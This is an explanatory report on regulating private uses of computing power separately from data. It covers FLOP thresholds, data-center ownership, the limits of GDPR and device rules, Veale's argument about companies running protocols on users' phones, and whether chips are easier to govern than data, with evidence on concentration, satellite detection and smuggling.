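# Regulating private uses of computing power independently of data

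## Computing power, data and the difference between regulating them

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity to carry out calculations. Governments have written a great deal of law about the information that computers handle, but much less about the computation itself. Regulating private uses of computing power independently of data would give companies legal duties based on how much computation they run, where, on whose machines or for what purpose, regardless of what data they use. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), because building and running AI models takes computing power on an industrial scale, and private companies control most of it.

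### Chips, data centers and FLOP

Chips supply computing power. Many of the chips that matter for AI descend from graphics processing units, which engineers first built to draw images on screens. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the current era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began using such chips to train AI systems.

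Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. An amount of computation is given in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second, just as distance is given in kilometers and a car's speed in kilometers per hour. The distinction matters because a law can limit either one. The chip designer NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for its H100, a widely used AI chip, at a precision common in AI work. That figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the calculation. Without the shortcut, the speed is half as high, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros). A hundred thousand H100s can together perform about 10^20 FLOP per second, so at full speed they would need 11 or 12 days to complete 10^26 FLOP. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another,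 and at 40 percent of full speed the job would take about a month.

Even specialists sometimes confuse the speed of computation with the amount. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act as a speed, when it is an amount. A machine running at 10^25 operations per second would need ten billion H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the worldwide total at about 15 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work as the different AI chips counted.

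Operators install AI chips by the thousand in data centers, which are buildings or whole campuses with the power, cooling and fast connections that the chips need. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, ranks New Carlisle in Indiana first as of November 2026, with capacity for about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site in September 2024, Colossus 1, held the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. By May 2026 the largest, Meta's Prometheus, held the equivalent of about 760,000.

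The owner of a data center is often not its user. Amazon owns the New Carlisle data center, and the AI developer Anthropic uses it. Oracle owns a site in Abilene, Texas, for OpenAI's use. Most AI developers rent computing power from compute providers, companies that sell or rent access to it. According to Sastry and colleagues, three providers dominate the market outside China: Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One site can also run many jobs at once for several customers. Anyone drafting a rule about computation therefore has to decide early whether the duty falls on the owner of the machines, the customer who runs the job, or both.

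AI uses computing power mainly for training and inference. Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to users' questions. A single training run takes vastly more computation than a single answer, but a popular service gives billions of answers. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing power already went to inference, and they cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. If that is right, a rule that counts only training leaves out most AI computation.

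Computing power is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains how they fit together: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Buchanan's example is GPT-3, an early language model. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text (data). They devised a method for predicting the next word, with around 175 billion parameters (algorithm), and then ran it on high-performance computers for days (computing power). Bernabei and colleagues observed in 2024 that legislators and scholars had debated data and algorithms intensely but put less emphasis on computing power.

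### Rules that begin with data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is typical of digital law in that it applies to the processing of personal data. It defines both terms broadly. Personal data means any information relating to a person who is identified or can be identified, for example by a name, an identification number, a location or an online identifier. Processing means almost anything one can do with such information, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining and erasing it. The definition sets no minimum amount of computation, so it covers opening one customer's file as well as training a model on ten million such files.

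The main duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides the purposes and means of the processing. A company that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a "processor" and has its own obligations. When a shop keeps its customer list on a rented server, the shop is normally the controller and the cloud company the processor, because owning the hardware does not make anyone a controller.

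Purpose matters a good deal under the GDPR, but only when personal data are involved. If no information relates to an identifiable person, the regulation does not apply, whatever the size or aim of the computation. It also exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book.

Much therefore depends on the definition of personal data, which the European institutions are still negotiating. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. One of them would have established that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published by the privacy association IAPP in October 2026, White reported that the member states had rejected this change and agreed to keep the existing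 definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position. If the Commission's wording had been adopted, the law could have stopped covering some computations even though the machines were still doing the same thing.

Copyright is a second kind of rule about data. It gives the owners of books, pictures, music and software control over copying, so a developer that copies such works to train a model needs either permission or a legal exception. Whether the copying is legal depends on who owns the work and what the law allows others to do with it. A developer that trains only on material it owns, or on material whose copyright has expired, doesn't need anyone else's permission, however many chips it uses.

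### Rules that begin with computation

Regulating computing power independently of data means imposing duties based on the amount, place, ownership or purpose of a computation, whatever data it uses. It is part of compute governance, the use of rules on chips, data centers or amounts of computation to pursue policy aims for AI. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counts government subsidies for chip factories and limits on chip exports as compute governance. Those measures affect who gets computing power. This report covers only what private parties owe the public when they use it.

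US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, used several of these triggers. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required companies to notify the government of a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations. This requirement depended on both the amount of computing power and its purpose, training. The order also covered clusters of chips within a single data center capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if the connections between the chips were fast enough. Companies had to report acquiring or possessing such a cluster, its location and its computing power, even if they had not yet run anything on it.

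The same order shows that independence from data is a matter of degree. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. The type of data affected the threshold but did not trigger the duty by itself, since small biological models did not have to be reported. "Independently of data" also describes only what triggers the duty, so a company that must report because of the size of its training run may well have to describe in that report what it trained on.

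"Private use" is also ambiguous. It can mean use by companies and individuals rather than the state, or use that outsiders cannot see. A company's public chatbot is private only in the first sense, though details of the computation behind it may be secret. A military laboratory's classified simulation is private only in the second sense.

The largest AI projects tend to be private in both senses. Sastry and colleagues write that private industry holds most AI computing power, and that before the 2023 order only the companies knew the details of their most advanced training runs; officials typically learned of a new model when the public did. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, sometimes by working backward from the cooling equipment visible outside. It estimates that its figure for a site's power is within a factor of 1.4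 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. This is accurate enough to show that a very large machine exists, but not which jobs it is running or for whom.

Disclosure alone will not address the concern that companies, rather than public bodies, direct so much computation, because a company that publishes everything still decides what to compute. A reporting duty may be enough if the concern is secrecy, but then there is no obvious reason to exempt government laboratories.

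### A laptop and 100,000 chips

Suppose a small firm in Lyon buys a list of 1,000 named people and uses a laptop to score how likely each of them is to repay a loan. The information is personal data because it relates to identified people. Automated scoring of a person's economic situation or reliability counts as profiling under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The firm is the controller because it chose the purpose and the means, and a business cannot claim the household exemption. The GDPR therefore applies in full, and it would still apply if the firm moved the work to a rented server. It would also cover a firm outside Europe that monitored the behavior of people in the Union.

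The laptop does so little computation that no sensible rule based on the amount would cover it. At a trillion FLOP per second, it would complete 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP in an hour, about what one H100 completes in four seconds.

Now suppose a company runs 100,000 H100s for months on data it generated itself, for example by having programs play games against one another, or invent mathematical problems and check the answers. At NVIDIA's maximum of 700 watts each, the chips alone could draw 70 megawatts. They would finish the laptop's hour of work in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Yet the game records and problems relate to no identifiable person, so the GDPR does not apply to them. Nobody else wrote the material, so no outsider has a copyright claim. Data law would treat the company the same way whether it was building a harmless chess program or something with serious military uses.

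Data law may not apply to this company, but it could. Companies often generate training data with an existing model, and if that model learned from the open web, its output can include facts about real people. Those facts would be personal data, so the GDPR's duties would apply. But those duties would concern the people in the data, who could be a trivial part of the project. If the company filtered out the names, the duties would no longer apply, and the computation would continue as before.

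A rule triggered by computation would instead cover the company with 100,000 chips and not the lender, though the lender may do more harm to the 1,000 people on its list than the company does to anyone. Such a rule therefore could not replace data protection. Many large AI projects would be subject to both, since they train on enormous collections of other people's text and images.

One argument for adding rules on private uses of computing power is that they are needed because some firms can now exercise power with less data. In *Some Commonly-Held but Shaky Assumptions about Data, Privacy and Power* (2023), the legal scholar Michael Veale argues that a large firm able to make people's devices follow its procedures can, under the right conditions, do without data it once had to collect, helped by confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's operator. Heim and colleagues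 argue that such rules would also be practical, because governments can observe and limit computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Chips are physical objects that officials can detect, count and withhold, and very few companies can make them.

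## Control over computation without access to the data

Veale argues in *Some Commonly-Held but Shaky Assumptions about Data, Privacy and Power* that a technology company can have power over people whose data it never sees, if it controls what their devices compute. Most worries about the power of such companies concern the data they hold. Veale takes up the argument from the device owner's side in *Rights for Those Who Unwillingly, Unknowingly and Unidentifiably Compute!* (2025).

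The argument starts from the technical claim that companies can learn from people, and act on them, without collecting their data. A phone can store a record of its owner's habits, choose a matching advertisement and report only that someone saw it. Many phones can also train a shared model together without anyone outside seeing what their owners typed.

Veale argues that if this works well enough, being able to run a protocol on other people's devices can replace a store of data. A protocol here is a fixed series of steps that many machines carry out together. The company must also be able to force users to follow the protocol. Apple can do that because it writes the iPhone's operating system, decides which apps run on it and sends out the updates, while a start-up with equally good cryptographers can't. Veale adds that data can matter less than the capacity to experiment, for instance by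 changing a service for some users and watching what they do. A regulator can order a company to share a dataset, but that capacity is much harder to share.

Equating privacy with confidentiality overlooks the harm that a computation can do without revealing anything about any individual. *Into the iPhone* (Veale, 2026) gives the example of a phone maker that wants to list the places in a city where LGBT people meet. Phones could infer from search histories which of their owners are probably LGBT, combine this with where those owners go, and report only places where large groups gather. The list would arguably be information about the city and not personal data about anyone, but a repressive government could still use it to decide where to send the police.

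### How devices compute together

The simplest technique behind this argument is local processing, in which a person's own device does the computation. A phone can recognize the faces in an album without sending the photos anywhere. The phone's maker learns nothing from this alone, so if it wants to learn something, it also needs a way to pool results from different devices.

Federated learning lets a company train a model on people's data without collecting the data. Veale explains it with phone keyboards, which guess the word a person meant to type and so have to keep up with new words and names. A company that collected everything people typed would also receive their passwords and encrypted messages. With federated learning, the company instead sends its current model to many phones. Each phone trains its copy briefly on what its owner has typed and sends back the adjustments to the model's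 parameters, without the text. The company averages the adjustments, updates the model and sends it out for another round.

The adjustments can reveal something about the text, so phones may add random noise before sending them. Suppose each phone reports a number between 0 and 1 and adds noise with a typical size of 100. A single report then reveals almost nothing, but averaging n reports shrinks the noise to about 100/√n. The remaining noise is 1 with 10,000 phones, as large as the whole range of true answers, but only 0.01 with 100 million phones, which is small enough for the average to be useful. The method therefore doesn't work for a company with few users, which supports Veale's point that control of a great many devices can substitute for a database.

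Apple does something similar with photos. In a feature that Veale calls Iconic Scenes, a model on the phone labels what each picture shows, and the phone adds noise to the label and the location. Apple builds a central database from these noisy descriptions, recording what people photograph in each place, which helps phones choose album covers.

### A sum over three phones

Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another. Suppose a keyboard company wants to know how often people typed a new slang word this week. The true counts are 3 on Ana's phone, 5 on Ben's and 4 on Chloe's. The phones do arithmetic as if on a clock numbered 0 to 99, so 0 follows 99 and 143 counts as 43.

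Each phone splits its count into three shares. It picks two of them at random and chooses the last so that all three add up to the count. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other phones.

| | Share for Ana's phone | Share for Ben's phone | Share for Chloe's phone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's count (3) | 41 | 77 | 85 | 203, counts as 3 |
| Ben's count (5) | 12 | 60 | 33 | 105, counts as 5 |
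| Chloe's count (4) | 90 | 8 | 6 | 104, counts as 4 |
| Total that each phone publishes | 43 | 45 | 24 | 112, counts as 12 |

Each phone adds up the shares it now holds and publishes only that total. The three totals come to 12, which matches the sum of the real counts, 3 + 5 + 4. Ana's phone has received a 12 from Ben's and a 90 from Chloe's, but these are random numbers compatible with any count. The result does reveal a little, because Ana can subtract her own count and learn that the other two typed the word nine times between them. If she and Chloe combined their counts, they could work out Ben's exactly. Among a million phones, nearly all would have to collude to expose one owner's count.

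If the company replaced the slang word with the name of a banned political party, the protocol would stay the same and each person's count would remain just as secret. But the company chooses which words to count and gets the result, and the phones' owners may not know about the change.

In some private computations, the participants know what is being computed and want the result. Veale's *Knowing without Seeing* describes a nationwide auction in which Danish farmers bid to supply sugar beet to the country's only buyer. In a survey, 80 percent of farmers were concerned about the secrecy of their bids, which the buyer could have used against them. A multi-party computation found the price at which supply met demand. Google and Mastercard used a related method to measure how much people spent after seeing an advertisement. Google knew who had seen the advertisement and Mastercard knew who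 had paid, but the method output only an aggregate. Unlike the farmers, who had chosen to take part in the auction, Mastercard's customers were only shopping.

Confidential computing gets a similar result from hardware. The chip has a protected area that runs code in isolation from the rest of the system, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office explains in *Trusted execution environments*. Data arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts and processes them inside this area, and only the result comes out. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Confidential Computing and Privacy* (2024), even administrators with special privileges cannot see inside it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* notes that phones as well as cloud servers can have such an area. The area can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what is running. Veale points out that companies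 could use attestations to check that people's devices are profiling them as the company wants.

### Contact tracing in 2020

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced a joint system for warning people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones broadcast random numbers over Bluetooth, change them every 10 to 20 minutes and store the numbers they receive from phones nearby. When a user tests positive and agrees to share the result, other phones check locally whether they have received that user's numbers. No central database records who met whom. *Blind-sided by privacy* (Sharon 2020) describes how warmly leading privacy experts received the system. The design drew on DP-3T, a protocol by European academics. Veale co-wrote the protocol, as he and Orla Lynskey told a UK parliamentary committee in their *Supplementary Written Evidence*.

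*It's Platforms All the Way Down* (Veale 2023) reports that France, Singapore, and England and Wales preferred to collect contacts centrally, but Apple and Google provided no interface that would let an app do so. The UK developed a centralized app anyway. *Data Justice and COVID 19* (Edwards 2020) reports that in June 2020 the head of the UK's tracing program said the app would detect contacts with only 4 percent of Apple phones. The UK seems to have abandoned the app for this reason.

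The two companies' control of the phones' software let them in effect settle a question of public health policy for several countries without seeing anyone's contacts. This case supports Veale's argument better than any of the others. It doesn't show that the companies chose badly, since a central register of who met whom is dangerous for a state to own, and Veale himself had helped to design the alternative. Sharon objects that unelected companies made the choice, and that their success in digital products gave them a say in medicine and politics. Some people also doubted the privacy case for the companies' design. Sharon cites the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, who warned that building the function into operating systems would leave the companies with a dormant capacity for mass surveillance.

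### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. The phone would compute a digital fingerprint of each photo and compare it, in encrypted form, with a list of fingerprints from child-protection organizations. The phone could not read the result, and Apple could learn nothing about the matches until an account had about 30 of them. Apple staff would then check the images before reporting anyone. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after heavy criticism and abandoned it in December 2022.

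For confidentiality alone, Apple's plan to scan pictures on the phone was arguably better than scanning on a company's servers, where the company can open every picture. Many critics objected to what else the phone could look for. The same system could search for other image fingerprints, and a government could order Apple to add those of images that dissidents share. Apple said it would refuse, but no one could tell from the cryptography whether it would, or for how long.

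The outcome does not quite fit Veale's argument, because people saw the problem, objected to Apple's plan on privacy grounds and stopped it without a new law. But they could object only because Apple had announced the plan in advance, and the technology itself would not have alerted them.

### Advertising inside the browser

Google's Privacy Sandbox is a less favorable test. Advertisers have long tracked people across websites with third-party cookies, small files that companies other than the site's owner store in the browser. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) argue in *Adtech and Realtime Bidding under European Data Protection Law* that the GDPR requires users' consent for the instant advertising auctions that use such tracking. Google proposed to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser and let the browser do part of the profiling. A component called Topics would sort the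 sites a person visited into several hundred subjects, pick the main ones each week and show advertisers up to three. Another component, Protected Audience, ran part of the auction on the person's device.

Google failed to make everyone follow its protocol, even though Chrome is the world's dominant browser. Competition authorities feared that Google would favor its own advertising business, and in 2022 the UK authority secured commitments from it about how it would proceed. Google gave up on removing the cookies in July 2024. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire most of the Sandbox, including Topics and Protected Audience, citing low adoption. Veale attributes the setback largely to the competition authorities. Whatever the cause, advertisers could and did keep using data. This supports Veale's condition that a company must be able to force others to follow its protocol, but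 it counts against his broader claim that data are becoming unimportant.

### What data law already reaches

The main reply to Veale is that European data law may already cover all of this, and he has made much of the case for that reply himself. Phones that store messages and locations hold personal data. In *Knowing without Seeing*, Veale calls it a "shaky argument" to say that cryptographic systems of this kind process no personal data. He cites the *Breyer* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that information can be personal data even if no single party has everything needed to identify someone.

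A company can be responsible for data it does not see. Under the GDPR, deciding the purposes and means of processing is enough to make it a controller, and several parties can be joint controllers. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court found that the operator of a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook because it had a say in which audience to measure, although it received only aggregate statistics. In the same year, the Court held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a joint controller of notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even without access to them. In 2024, it held that IAB Europe, an advertising industry body that had written the rules by which other companies record users' consent, could be a joint controller even without direct access to the data. IAB Europe closely resembles the company in Veale's argument because it wrote a protocol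 that others ran.

Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law of 2002, goes further because it protects the device itself. Anyone who stores information on a person's device, or gains access to information already there, needs consent, unless this is necessary to transmit a communication or to provide a service the person has asked for. This applies whether or not the information is personal. Recital 7 of the EU's Data Act describes the directive in the same way. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, took the view in 2024 that the article also applies when software computes something on a phone and sends the result to a company. On that reading, the LGBT venue list would need the consent of everyone whose phone contributed. Veale accepts that the article may give people a way to opt out but finds it blunt. If courts read its wording as broadly as possible,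 almost everything online would involve consent requests.

So data law usually applies, but its effect is less certain because many of its rights assume that somebody can find the record. A person may ask a controller for a copy of their data or demand that it erase them, but a company that has designed its systems so that it cannot see the data can answer that it has nothing to look up. According to Veale, Apple has refused people access to data from Siri, its voice assistant, on similar grounds. *When data protection by design and data subject rights clash*, by Veale, Binns and Ausloos, deals with privacy features that get in the way of privacy rights. The GDPR also provides for human review of important automated decisions, but this safeguard is of little use if no human can see what went into the decision.

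### EDPS v SRB and the Digital Omnibus

A September 2025 judgment gave companies a new argument. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

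In *EDPS v SRB* the Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data. They may fall outside data protection law for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The SRB could identify them, however, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not the recipient, Deloitte, could identify them.

After *EDPS v SRB*, a company that receives only sums or noisy averages can argue that it is in Deloitte's position, but the comparison is weak if the company also designed the computation. Deloitte received a file that someone else had prepared, while a phone maker running a protocol decides what the phones do with data that are personal while on the phones. The joint-controller cases cover that role, and *EDPS v SRB* did not overrule them. It is still unsettled how far a company can be a controller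 of data that would be anonymous in its own hands.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposed to write this recipient-by-recipient test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. It also proposed to split the device rule, so that the GDPR would govern access to personal data on an individual's device, with added exceptions such as measuring the audience of one's own service, and Article 5(3) would govern the rest. A company would then have to decide whether the information on a phone was personal before it knew which rule to follow, which it doesn't have to do now. Until the Parliament and the member states agree on a text, Article 5(3) and the existing definition, as the Court reads it, continue to apply.

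### Refusing to take part, and answering for the result

A right to refuse would let people keep their devices out of a computation without giving up the devices. Veale asks whether people who contribute to an ethically questionable computation bear some responsibility for it, and whether the law should help them decline. For example, in 2019 Apple remotely reprogrammed iPhones to detect lost items nearby and report their locations for its Find My network. Veale cites figures from US police departments, which recorded 50 cases over eight months in which women reported being tracked by AirTags, Apple's small tracking tags, that they did not own. Passers-by unknowingly supply the tags' locations through their phones.

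Letting users refuse is technically feasible, because Apple already enforces their refusals against other companies. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask users' permission to track them across other companies' apps, through a prompt that Apple designed and apps cannot skip. If users decline, the operating system withholds the identifier that makes such tracking easy, though Veale notes that much tracking continues by other means. Apple would have to offer a similar switch for its own computations voluntarily or be required to by law.

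Individual refusal does little to change the result, though. When 100 million phones contribute to an average, one missing phone makes no visible difference. A gay man who kept his phone out of the venue list would still find his local bar on it. Protecting him would require a duty on the company that chose the question and received the answer, whether or not it ever held any data. That duty could include publishing which computations the company runs on customers' devices and why, giving notice before changing their purpose, and letting outsiders test the results. Testing would be difficult. Veale's paper *Denied by Design* observes that even the developers of such systems can lack data on how they behave, and that outside researchers have more difficulty still.

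The United Kingdom already has a notice duty of roughly this kind, which shows the risks of the approach as well as how it could work. Under a 2024 amendment to the Investigatory Powers Act, makers of phone operating systems must notify a minister of changes that might affect their ability to hand over data under a warrant. The minister can then use other powers to block the change, so Veale sees the duty as a form of gatekeeping. Changes in what devices do trigger the duty, but its purpose is to keep surveillance possible.

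Duties like these would have to depend on the purpose of a computation and on whose machines carry it out, because the amount of computation is a poor guide. If each of 100 million phones performed ten additions for a secure sum, the total would be a billion additions, which a single H100 could do in about a millionth of a second.

Neither of the EU's newer digital laws contains such a duty. The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones and to share operating system features with competitors. Veale reports that no notable alternatives had emerged by 2026, and that Apple had switched off some functions in Europe to avoid sharing them. The act may help a rival that wants to run its own protocol on people's phones, but it offers much less to an owner who doesn't want to take part in any protocol. Veale also observes that competition law in general barely addresses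 whether the purposes of a computation are politically legitimate.

The Data Act gives users of connected products, such as cars and household appliances, access to the data those products generate. It also forbids a "data holder" from using non-personal data from the product without a contract with the user. This contract requirement comes closer to a right of refusal than the access right does, but a manufacturer can include the permission in the terms of sale. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* would replace this clause with a separate provision on how data holders may use data. The act also applies to data recipients, public bodies and cloud providers, but it defines none of these categories by who directs a computation (Osborne Clarke, 2025). A company that leaves the data on the device can argue that it isn't a data holder.

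## Is computing power easier to govern than data?

The amount of computing power is a poor trigger for legal duties when computations are spread over people's phones. Large AI projects are different because they need machines that are hard to hide and that few companies can make. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports their argument for the largest projects, but much less for small ones, where data can be easier to control.

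### The four properties

Outsiders may be able to detect a large computing cluster from its electricity use and physical site. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling, and it occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection.

Computing power is excludable, meaning whoever holds it can stop others from using it. A chip's owner can refuse to rent it out or can unplug it. Computing power is also what economists call "rival", because a chip busy with one job can't do another at the same time.

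Computing power is quantifiable because officials can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth.

A supply chain is concentrated if a few companies control steps that others can't easily take over. The chip supply chain is concentrated today and could become less so, whereas chips will remain physical objects.

Data lack most of these properties. Anyone who has downloaded a public dataset can easily copy it, even if the publisher deletes the original. Researchers call this the "copy problem", and it applies to algorithms too. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI and the resulting trained model as follows.

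| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgments, and they compare data in general with the scarcest kind of computing power, high-end chips in data centers. A gaming laptop would rate poorly on detectability, and a laboratory's unpublished measurements might rate well on excludability.

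Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, to build AI models in data centers there that had advanced NVIDIA chips. They planned to take the finished models home. The engineers could carry the data and the models across borders in a suitcase, while the chips stayed in the data centers. But they still used the chips, so keeping chips out of a country does not stop its companies from using them abroad.

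### Who owns the chips and who makes them

Ownership of AI chips is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

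A government could therefore locate most AI chips by questioning five companies, but it would need to ask more questions to learn who uses them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI thinks these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Rules that applied only to them would miss the rest, including the chips that Google and Meta use to select advertisements.

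Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips that other companies design, had 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of chips. Sastry and colleagues put TSMC's 2020 share of advanced chips at about 90 percent. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits.

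Chip design is less concentrated than the figures from 2024 suggest. Sastry and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the market for data center graphics processors at more than 90 percent. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts its share of all AI computing power at just over 60 percent, with Google and Amazon accounting for most of the rest. NVIDIA's share may not have fallen as far as this implies, because the older figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI found that Google's lead among owners of AI computing power comes from chips it designed. TSMC manufactures those chips too, so more competition in design has not removed the manufacturing bottleneck.

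Controls at these bottlenecks give the excluded customers a reason to build a second supply chain. NVIDIA's share of China's AI server market fell from a claimed 95 percent before US sanctions to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese chipmakers took 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. The Chinese chain is still far behind. AI chips need fast, high-bandwidth memory to keep them supplied with data, and Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028.

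Only a few governments can use the bottlenecks directly, chiefly those of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. A regulator in Brazil or Kenya has authority over data centers in its territory and companies that do business there, but it can't tell TSMC what to make.

### Finding large sites

The AI chips sold by early 2026 would together draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Machines on that scale are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 the group had mapped 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. It used satellite images and permits, and had no authority to inspect buildings or demand records. Much of the other 56 percent may be in sites that nobody has studied yet, rather than in hidden ones.

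Satellite images can show a site in fair detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates a data center in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Epoch AI says analysts judged one of its buildings operational because it was structurally complete and moving fans had left colored marks in the images.

Identifying the user is harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a larger site in the same region has the equivalent of 123,000 H100 chips, but it names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as the possible owner and user of the chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one of several verification methods.

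A developer that wanted to escape notice could use a smaller site, but it would have to work more slowly. A site with 100,000 H100s could complete 10^26 FLOP in about a month and would need roughly 140 megawatts, since a whole data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips. A site with 10,000 would need only about 14 megawatts and be much less conspicuous, but the job would take more than nine months. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, so the developer would fall behind competitors that didn't hide. The delay should be less reassuring to a government that worries about what a model can do rather than how it ranks against others.

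### Training across many locations

Sastry and colleagues warn that training could become harder to detect if it is spread across many data centers. Developers usually put the chips for a training run close together because the chips must constantly exchange results. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. This resembles federated learning, with clusters of AI chips in place of phones.

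Groups working over the internet have trained real but small models in similar ways. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion training tokens, took roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is eight times as much but still about 200 times less than 10^26.

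Large companies also spread training runs across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023. That didn't make the project hard to find, because every site was large and Google owned them all.

Spreading a training run over many places does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and somebody still has to buy or rent them, mostly from the same few companies. Decentralized training is therefore a bigger problem for a regulator that relies on satellite images than for one with access to sales and rental records. The problem could grow with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success, because separate machines can make the attempts with little contact between them. In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way.

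### Smuggled chips and legal detours

The US restrictions on selling AI chips to China are the largest test of excludability so far. They show how well a government can withhold chips from determined buyers, although they regulate who gets computing power rather than what private owners may do with it.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates. The first starts from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege left legal channels, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, for a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volumes they handle, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass those sellers, for a median of about 700,000.

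The range is wide largely because the share of smuggling that gets detected is unknown. Epoch AI's central assumption is about a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

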